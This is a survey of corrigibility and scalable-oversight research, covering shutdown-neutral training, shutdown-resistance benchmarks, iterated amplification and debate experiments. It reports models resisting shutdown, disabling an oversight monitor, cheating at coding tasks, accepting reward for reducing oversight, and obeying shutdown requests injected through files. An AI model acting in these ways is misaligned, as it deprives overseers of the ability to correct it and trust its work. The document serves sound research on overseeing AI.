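| Discount λ | Anything strictly between 0 and 1 | 0.9 for later gridworld agents, 0.8 for a language model |
| Runs grouped together | More than one | 32 in the later experiments |
| Lengths offered | At least two | Two at a time, such as 4 or 8 steps |
| Shutdown | The end of the trajectory | The moment the time runs out |

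The first two choices, the discount and the group size, can matter in practice. The proof covers every permitted value of both, but only for agents that have found the best policy, and real training often stops short of it. The last choice matters because nobody in these gridworlds tells the agent to stop. The experiments therefore test only whether the agent chooses randomly between lengths, and the link from that to accepting shutdown rests on the theory.

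### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. With an ordinary reward, the agents scored 0.67 or 0.64 on Usefulness, depending on the training algorithm, and 0 on Neutrality. With DReST, they scored 0.74 on Usefulness under both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality. The agents with the ordinary reward did better in training, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. A 79/21 split would score 0.75 on Neutrality, which is well short of the perfect randomness in the proof.

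They also gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, similar choices described in words. After DReST training, it chose the long run 436 times in 1,000 and the short run 564 times, and always took the best coin. When offered a higher expected reward for reducing human oversight, a model with ordinary training accepted 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. This is a big drop, but a model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would also accept about 50% of the time.

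A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a more informative test. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of being shut down late with a score of 9. It can change these odds to 30% and 70%, but doing so would lower its score by one point in either case. Changing the odds would raise its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximizer would do it, but Thornley's agent would not. DReST training reduced the average probability of changing the odds from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, and both results are too far below one half to be explained by random choice.

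Thornley's argument requires that a model never change the odds, however, and how close these models come depends on how developers pick an answer from the model's probabilities. If they always take the most likely answer, Qwen changes the odds on 0.6% of prompts and Llama on none, down from 59% and 53%. If they sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, which is a common way to run a language model, Qwen still changes the odds about 30% of the time. A philosophical proposal has no reason to include this setting, but it matters a great deal in a working system.

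### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the Usefulness score fails to reflect a loss of performance. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. Both have perfect Usefulness. If the long-run coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501 and still score perfectly.

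Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley's theory partly addresses this gap. The agent chooses at random only when it knows exactly how long each option will last, and it won't know that outside training. It should then behave like a person who takes the chance of dying as given and still saves for old age. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this prediction. Even if it holds, an agent whose paid computing time was running out would not give up anything to buy more, even when one more hour would complete a month's work. The scheme is meant to produce this reluctance, so how much usefulness is lost depends on how often useful work requires an agent to extend its own running time.

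Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Thorstad expects an AI that cares at all about what people want to obey an urgent order too, as the robot in the off-switch game does. A programming mistake, as in Carey's example, could still prevent this. Thornley intends same-length preferences as a backup for such cases, so Thorstad's objection is more about how often people would need the backup than about whether it works.

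### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also objects that Thornley's agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. In an example of Thornley's, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. An agent that gives equal weight to the shorter and longer runs chooses the $3, even if it has only a 1% chance of lasting that long. Developers can train in different weights, but the agent won't adjust them when its chance of surviving changes.

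Hudson's alternative lets the agent refuse, without penalty, any change to its goal, including shutdown, that arrives through an approved channel. The agent therefore has no reason to use resources to block the message. Training then rewards each action with the total reward the agent would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

Suppose that, for an agent that refuses shutdown, going straight to a target is worth 10 and taking a detour to block the shutdown signal first is worth 9. If accepting shutdown earns a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting is worth 11, while going straight and refusing is worth 10, as is taking the detour and accepting. The agent therefore goes straight and accepts. It considers only the reward for its current action, so being shut down afterwards does not lower the value of accepting.

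Hudson proved that this works for nearly any goal and doesn't reduce performance until somebody requests a change. Like Holtman's proof, the performance result assumes that the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has. Blocking the signal must also have at least some downside for the agent. Developers still have to decide which channels to approve and how large to make the bonus. An extension covers new agents that the agent builds, but it requires a list of the actions that count as building one, and Hudson does not offer a general definition.

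In the main gridworld test, an agent walked over two tiles that could each send a shutdown signal, one through an approved channel and the other through an unapproved one. Hudson compared five training configurations, running each 64 times. When both tiles were active, the transformed agents accepted the approved shutdown in 57 of the 64 runs, which was about as many as possible because the tile sent its signal only 90% of the time. Agents with an ordinary reward accepted it in 4 runs, and agents that earned an extra 128 points for shutting down accepted it in 6.

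The last result is strange, because reaching the target earned only 32 points. In theory, an agent offered 128 should step back onto the tile repeatedly until it gets a signal it can accept. The trained agents walked on to the target instead. Hudson reports this and says it doesn't affect the conclusion, since nobody wants an agent that seeks shutdown. But it weakens the comparison, because these agents hadn't learned how to earn the most reward, so their failure is little evidence of what the same reward would do with more training. All the agents began with 512 practice runs in which they refused every signal. Afterward, transformed agents earned their bonus at every step where they were willing to accept, whereas the others earned theirs only if a shutdown happened, which was probably harder to discover. In a second gridworld, where agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting worked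 almost as well as the transformation, with agents accepting 96% of updates under the reward and 98% under the transformation.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt instead of training them. The rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73% to 1%. They still cheated at their coding task about 92% of the time, so accepting oversight did not improve their conduct on the task in this test.

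### Asking a language model to stop

Most developers tell a language model to stop, and the results depend on how they phrase the instruction. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of math problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if it interrupted their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%.

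Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and found no resistance once they either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. Much of the original resistance may have come from unclear instructions, although that can't easily explain why Grok 4 responded so differently from the other two.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more situations by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. It ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions in the recording. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those from Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers.

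Rates varied widely around these averages. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In the developer conversations, it ignored or postponed 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 1.4% across all models and wordings. Rates also changed between the start and end of a task, but not in a consistent direction. On SWE-bench, the rate for all models rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, while Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

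Scoring also requires deciding what counts as non-compliance. Biyani and colleagues included postponements. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses they classified from the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected "postpone". Counting only explicit refusals and postponements would have missed most failures on the programming tasks, where models usually just carried on working.

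Removing the signature check changed the results more than any of this. Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests without the check, and also hid unauthorized shutdown requests, which a model should ignore, in files and query results that the models read as part of their work.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
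|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In Terminal-Bench tasks without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed genuine shutdown requests much more often than Fable 5. But it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, which did not come from the people responsible for it, so obedience to genuine requests is not enough to show that a model is corrigible. With the check available on the same tasks, Fable 5's failure rate on genuine requests rounds to zero.

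## Which overseer did iterated amplification mean, and what did its experiments test?

An AI that accepts correction helps only if the people responsible for it can tell good work from bad, and for some tasks they can't. For example, nobody can hold a whole city's transit plan in their head, and it may take ten years to find out whether the plan was any good. Paul Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks like this, but careful readers disagreed about what the person supervising the AI was supposed to see.

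### How the scheme works

Suppose a planner called Hugh has to choose between two transit designs. He splits the choice into smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and gives each question to a copy of an AI assistant. He reads the answers and decides. Developers then train the assistant to give his decision directly, and Hugh uses the improved assistant in the next round.

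At the start, the assistant answers at random, so Hugh gets no useful help. It first learns to answer the questions he can answer alone, then the ones he can answer with the help it can now give, and so on. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody has to supply correct answers. For instance, the system learns Hugh's judgment about how much disruption a cheaper design is worth from how he combines the assistants' answers. The copies can also work together very inefficiently, since ten only have to do slightly better than one for the assistant to have something to learn.

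In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes the ideal behind this process as a machine that answers any question exactly as a person named Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. A commenter objected that many different machines probably fit this circular definition. For example, if Hugh always repeated what the machine told him, a machine that gave the same silly answer to everything would fit. Developers can avoid this by starting with Hugh alone and adding one layer of help at a time, but the definition doesn't require them to.

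Christiano and colleagues listed three decisions they had to make before building anything: which tasks to train on, how Hugh and the assistants work together, and how the assistant learns from the result. They did not list how much Hugh may read at a time, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Two pictures of the overseer

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two kinds of overseer in Christiano's writing. One, which he called high-bandwidth, is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the task and the assistants' answers as that time allows, and tries to be helpful. The other, low-bandwidth, sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit covers the assistants' answers as well as the original question, so longer material has to pass from copy to copy without any copy reading all of it. Saunders first pictured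 a high-bandwidth overseer and changed his mind partly because of comments by Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions.

Christiano restricted the overseer for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worried that some message, perhaps a clever argument, would persuade him to sabotage the work. Ten copies of him would all fall for it, so a vote among them wouldn't help. He proposed breaking every question down until each piece was too simple to contain such an attack.

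To estimate how simple that is, he started from how many messages people could test. One person writing a test message every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would. He therefore thought a team could check whether 10⁸ random messages contained an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on that number and unsafe with 10³⁰, but did not know where in between the danger began. Saunders calculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs allows about 10 words of ordinary English, and a set of 10³⁰ about 38 words.

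Christiano also tried to define "simple" mathematically. Imagine someone who makes up questions at random, and let μ(*Q*) be the probability that they come up with question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then −log₂ μ(*Q*), so questions that come up often count as simple. Half the time, this person picks a random question and then picks one of the *N* subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion *Q*′ therefore gets some probability from every question *Qᵢ* that could lead to it:

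μ(*Q*′) > Σ μ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*

The subquestion "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If *N* is 16, a subquestion counts as simpler than the original as long as the original accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that could have led to it, so each split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano added that this could not be the right definition and encouraged others to work on a better one. Anyone who builds the low-bandwidth version therefore has only a rough limit on complexity, with no accepted way to measure it.

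The restriction also makes the system less capable. If nobody may read a whole French sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this, provided the system learns to make safe use of outside help such as human translators. Saunders notes that developers could write down the person's response to every input in a finite set and use the resulting lookup table in place of the person. Any doubt that many copies of a lookup table could do a task therefore applies to the low-bandwidth version too.

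Christiano had some evidence that tiny pieces can be enough. He had tried a game in which two people argue about whether a picture shows a cat. The argument moves from ears to lines to pixels, and the judge may look at a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that amplification could classify images. A commenter replied that this works only for differences people can describe, and that most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

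Saunders sorted the arguments about the scheme by the overseer they apply to:

| Consideration | Overseer who reads freely | Overseer limited to small inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The system will think as people do, with ordinary common sense | Applies | Mostly doesn't, because people must first turn their thinking into small explicit steps |
| Developers could try a version right away | Applies | Doesn't, because they must first learn to split tasks into tiny pieces safely |
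| A capable person can deal with philosophical puzzles as they come up | Applies in part | Doesn't, because someone has to work out a method beforehand |
| One misled copy can mislead the rest | A serious danger | Less of a danger, if small inputs really are safe |
| Christiano expects the scheme to keep working as AI improves | Only if other techniques make it secure | Applies |

He warned readers not to mix claims about the two versions. Someone might find the free-reading version plausible because it resembles ordinary teamwork, then become more confident in it because Christiano is optimistic, although Christiano's optimism mostly concerns the restricted version. The written proposal doesn't settle which version to build, so two developers could both follow it faithfully and build systems with different strengths and weaknesses. Even people who had studied Christiano's posts closely misunderstood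 his views. Christiano endorsed *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) as a fair account of them, but he had asked its writer to correct serious errors in earlier drafts.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, complained of "a lot of free variables". Christiano's answers to his objections often seemed to solve one problem by making another worse. For example, a civilization of long-lived Christianos might do well, but the training method needs so many examples that each simulated person can work for only a day. Yudkowsky asked how people who begin the day knowing arithmetic and reach algebra by evening could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected that they would be carrying out the steps of a program none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not control what it did. Christiano agreed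 that the difficulties were real. He proposed to "actually run the experiment" on simpler problems to find out whether such workers could solve hard ones.

### Imitation or approval

Yudkowsky was most interested in the possibility that the assistant might imitate a person exactly. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's cube, the program may also secretly send phone signals, because nobody tested for that. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such side effects. Christiano replied that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and that he didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some view of the AI's internal workings could detect the side effects.

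Developers therefore have to choose whether to train the assistant to reproduce what the amplified overseer says (imitation) or to produce answers that the overseer rates highly (approval). Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Once the amplified overseer can do things that the assistant cannot reproduce, every attempt to imitate it will be wrong in some way, and someone has to decide which errors matter least. The overseer's ratings can decide this, but they also give the assistant an incentive to mislead the overseer. Yudkowsky expected an AI much smarter than its overseers to exploit their weaknesses.

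### A program in place of the overseer

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took Hugh's role. In one of the five tasks, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to find where an item ends up after several applications of the rule. For five applications, the program asks the model where the item is after two, asks where the resulting item is after two more, and then looks up the last application. The model then trains to give the final answer directly.

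A second model learned to imitate the program, so the researchers had to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The assistants needed modestly more training steps than models trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. This was good evidence that the loop can be stable, since a model that learns from answers built on its own earlier answers could easily have gone wrong.

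Neither the program nor its imitator had access to the whole problem at once, which makes this overseer closer to the low-bandwidth one. But a hand-written program can't be misled by a clever argument, so the experiments did not test the security that the restriction was meant to provide. Training also has to cover every subquestion that will come up. The researchers could easily choose questions that ensured this, whereas someone working on transit plans would have to discover what the subquestions are.

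### People who see only part of the task

Ought, a nonprofit research group, used people where Christiano and colleagues had used a program. It wanted to know whether factored cognition works, meaning whether people can solve or check a task when each of them sees only a small part of it. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes software that limited how long participants could work and how many characters they could receive or send. The software also let "oracles", participants with full information, answer the subquestions from which the researchers would learn least about whether splitting a task works.

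In a relay experiment that fall, 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems that would take one of them, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes. Each person had ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. In 48 hours of total work, they started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 people took turns, and the last person's code still had a one-line error. A participant later recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it.

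These players could read anything they had time for, so they were closer to the high-bandwidth overseer, though they had less time than even Saunders's minimum. They worked in a chain and could not delegate to several people at once. The organizers didn't conclude much from the result, because most players were inexperienced, the work was spread thinly over many problems, and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

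Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that in March participants switched from splitting up the work of producing an answer to splitting up the work of checking one. Producing answers in pieces had required extremely large trees of subquestions for any interesting task. Ought was also moving from imitation to approval, because it wanted a measure of better and worse behavior for models that cannot imitate people exactly.

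In the new setup, two experts gave different answers to a question about an album review, and a judge had to decide which expert was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters, and each question to the experts started the same game again with a new judge. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore. It reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

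A 650-character passage is around 110 words, almost three times the 38 words that correspond to Christiano's unsafe figure of 10³⁰. Ought's judges were therefore not low-bandwidth overseers in Christiano's sense, although they saw much less than someone who reads the whole review.

### Forty-nine argument trees

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports a simpler test by a team that included Saunders. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review then saw single steps and estimated how likely each was to hold. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these argument trees, 24 with true claims and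 25 with false ones.

At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Ought had to decide how to combine their estimates and what threshold the result had to meet. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%. With a threshold of 20%, the step passes if Ought uses the median but fails if it uses the 25th percentile. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

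| Percentile used | Threshold | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51. The highest-scoring setting (0.67) and the lowest (0.55) each accepted ten claims, of which nine were true under the highest and six under the lowest. The same judgments therefore look like a modest success or almost no success, depending on a rule that Christiano's proposal doesn't supply. However, Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, and the two scores differ by six trees, so a new batch of reviews might well favor a different rule.

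Amplification also depends on further splitting producing better answers, and the test of this was inconclusive. With the best settings for each case, accuracy was 0.65 when judges compared claims directly with quotations and 0.69 when they used subclaims as an intermediate step. Ought did not consider this a clear difference.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and two quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into one short quotation. Deeper trees might help, but long arguments can also hide errors that nobody can locate, a problem amplification shares with debate.

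Nobody trained a model on the judgments, and Ought's staff wrote claims to suit the format. Ought called the work exploratory and planned deeper trees and longer texts. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), said the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there would be more. Ought later published about forecasting and Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. It also argued that developers should supervise the process a system uses to reach its answers rather than the outcomes.

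### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarize whole books. They used a fixed rule to cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote their own summaries or picked the better of two, and the model trained on the results.

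Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours, and splitting the book up cut the time needed for each piece of feedback by a factor of more than 50. On popular books from 2020, over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but summaries written by people were still much better on average.

Wu and colleagues also limited what their overseers could read. Someone comparing two summaries of a long section saw only the shorter summaries the model had worked from, not the book. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting people consult the original text, which might have stopped errors from accumulating. They decided against it because their models could take in only a limited amount of text and because it would have made the job harder. They therefore restricted the overseer for practical reasons rather than for security, and the overseer still read hundreds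 of words at a time.

Because of the restriction, the model summarized one scene of *Pride and Prejudice* without seeing the rest of the chapter. In the scene, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Under these rules, a person judging a summary at the next level up could not notice the mistake.

The experiment left out two parts of Christiano's scheme. A program did all the splitting, so the results don't show whether people or models can split up a task that has no obvious places to divide it. Even for books, moving the cuts at random changed the summaries significantly. Wu and colleagues also skipped the final distillation, which would have trained a model to go from a book to its summary in one step. Training on every level of the tree worked no better than training on the first few passages and their joint summary. Among the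 largest models trained on all levels, the last was worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

The experiments did compare imitation and approval as training targets, on single passages. A model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human-written summaries, and people made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Training for approval therefore took less human time to get good summaries from this model. It also taught the model odd habits, and at one point many summaries began by saying that some character "reflects". That is harmless in a book summary, but exact imitation would rule out such unrequested additions.

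### Can people split up hard problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can in general split problems into smaller parts, and thinks human organizations already provide most of the evidence. Assembly lines show that some work splits well. But to rely on amplification for alignment, people would have to split nearly every problem they met, and one they couldn't split could block the rest.

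He also expects persuasive messages to spread. A copy of Hugh deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing, each copy passes it upward. A huge tree would then select for whatever convinces people, true or false, even if every copy means well. Saunders had listed a similar danger for overseers who read freely, and Christiano meant his limit on inputs to prevent it.

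Wei Dai was also skeptical of amplification, but he thought Wentworth's comparison with organizations was weak. He argued that economists blame many organizational failures on members' conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person want the same thing and can put unlimited labor into coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other during the pandemic but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house for the infection risk. The housemates could then see how much an outing was worth to someone by whether that person would pay for it, which they hadn't been able to learn through goodwill alone.

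These examples make it hard to believe that shared goals remove the overhead of coordination. Amplification can tolerate a lot of overhead, though, as long as the team does a little better than one copy would. It fails if some important problems can't be solved by splitting them up, however much work goes into it. Experiments on programming puzzles, film reviews and novels can't settle whether such problems exist, because those tasks are too easy.

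### Delegation among AI systems

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried splitting problems into steps with GPT-3 alone. On the simplest nested arithmetic expressions, GPT-3 got 66% right when the examples in its prompt showed each step, and 15% when they showed only the answers. With three layers of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 2%. On word problems, it got about 22% right with worked steps, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting helped when a known procedure supplied the steps, and much less when the model had to find them. EleutherAI used no overseer in these tests and did not train GPT-3 on the results.

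*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent gets. Successive rounds of amplification form a similar chain, in which each assistant helps to oversee the next. But the calculation compares the systems' strength and doesn't address whether anyone can split up a real task.

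Many AI products now let one agent divide a job among others, which looks a lot like Hugh and his assistants. Christiano and colleagues gave a way to distinguish such products from amplification when they compared their method with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching ahead and then training on what the search found. AlphaZero could check its progress against the rules for winning, while the only standard in amplification is how the overseer chooses questions and combines answers.

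A team of coding agents that trains on whether its software passes tests is therefore closer to AlphaZero. The team's success is evidence that delegation makes AI more capable, which amplification needs, but it gives little evidence about whether the AI would still follow a trusted person's wishes after many rounds of delegation and training. To test that, experimenters would need tasks without an automatic score, and they would have to decide how much the person at the top may read.

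## What rules did debate between humans turn out to need?

In debate, the two sides decide most of what the judge reads. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each system tries to maximize its chance of winning. Their sample instruction to the judge was "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

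Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best choice. If both sides play well, they argue about whatever is most likely to change the result, so one short exchange can stand in for all the arguments the judge never hears, such as those about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

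### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues supported this idea with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that has limited time. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence, it can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check. Each extra round of replies lets it handle harder questions. If the length of the debate grows moderately with the size of the question, the program can handle a class of problems called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

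For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has to do some addition and check one number instead of a million.

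But Bob has to know, each time, which half contains the mistake. Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows. They acknowledged this assumption and a second one, that the judge never makes an error, and described the result as an analogy.

The experiment with handwritten digits used a search program for both debaters and let it consult the judge, so it approximated very strong play. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Both this result and the 88.9% accuracy with six pixels depended on a rule that the liar name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar did best with 8s and 9s, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part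 of the digit, so an honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### Physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI replaced the AI systems with people in the second half of 2019. The team included Christiano and Irving, two of the three people who wrote the proposal. The debaters understood a physics puzzle well, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew much less physics. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted puzzles that take several strands of reasoning but little mathematics. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why.

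At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after reading a single explanation. The team worried that paid online workers were rushing through the transcripts. When it brought in better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, the results were still unreliable.

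The team then stopped looking for a statistical edge and set a harder target. Judges had to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. In an interview with Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, Barnes described the work as "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be the models and played to win. The team changed the rules when a dishonest strategy worked.

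### Failures and repairs

The dishonest debater could often win by not answering questions. One debater, asked about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges also lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. The other side had to concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

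This format let a debater create a false overall impression using only true claims. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, and none of them was wrong. The team added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could pursue that question instead of attacking a claim.

Judges couldn't always tell whether a claim was true. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, because France has no king. Debaters therefore argued instead about which of two answers to a question was better.

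Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Debaters had little room to define their terms, so the dishonest one could decide later what a term had meant. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater can say "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent then objects that 5 appears in both groups, the debater can say "between" excludes it. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice and the air inside it or the ice alone, whichever helped at the time.

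The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. The opponent then either learns which claim to challenge or, if the answers are inconsistent, can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

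Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed ways to approximate the rule that AI debaters would follow. Players could return to an earlier round and replay it whenever an answer surprised the opponent, but that depends on good faith. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

Debates could loop because of how the team chose the next point. If it picked at random between the two debaters' suggestions, the dishonest one could keep suggesting the same question, and the debate might never reach a point simple enough to judge. Debaters therefore had to give up a small part of their score to continue, and the debate ended if neither was willing to.

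Counting only wins turned out to be a problem when debaters gave probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the higher figure looks better, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of these debates. Training on wins alone would therefore teach both sides to exaggerate.

The team switched to scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so debaters train to get the highest average score instead of the most wins. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% probability and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, more than the honest one when the claim is true. When it is false, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, less. Over 100 such claims,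 98 of them true, exaggerating gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6.

This rule made another necessary. An honest debater may know that one of two claims is false without knowing which. If the debater gives each a 50% chance of being true and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will infer a 25% chance that both are true. Debaters therefore state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then give the first claim 50% and the second 0%, since the second must be false if the first is true.

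Other changes concerned only the experiment. The team selected judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. It also let debaters ask a "question-definer" what a puzzle meant, so they wouldn't spend the debate arguing about its wording.

### Choices the team left open

The 2019 rules did not settle who picks which challenged objection to pursue. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. They could do this because they had assigned the roles, but developers training an AI won't know which debater is dishonest. The later rules use random selection and payments, so they don't require that knowledge.

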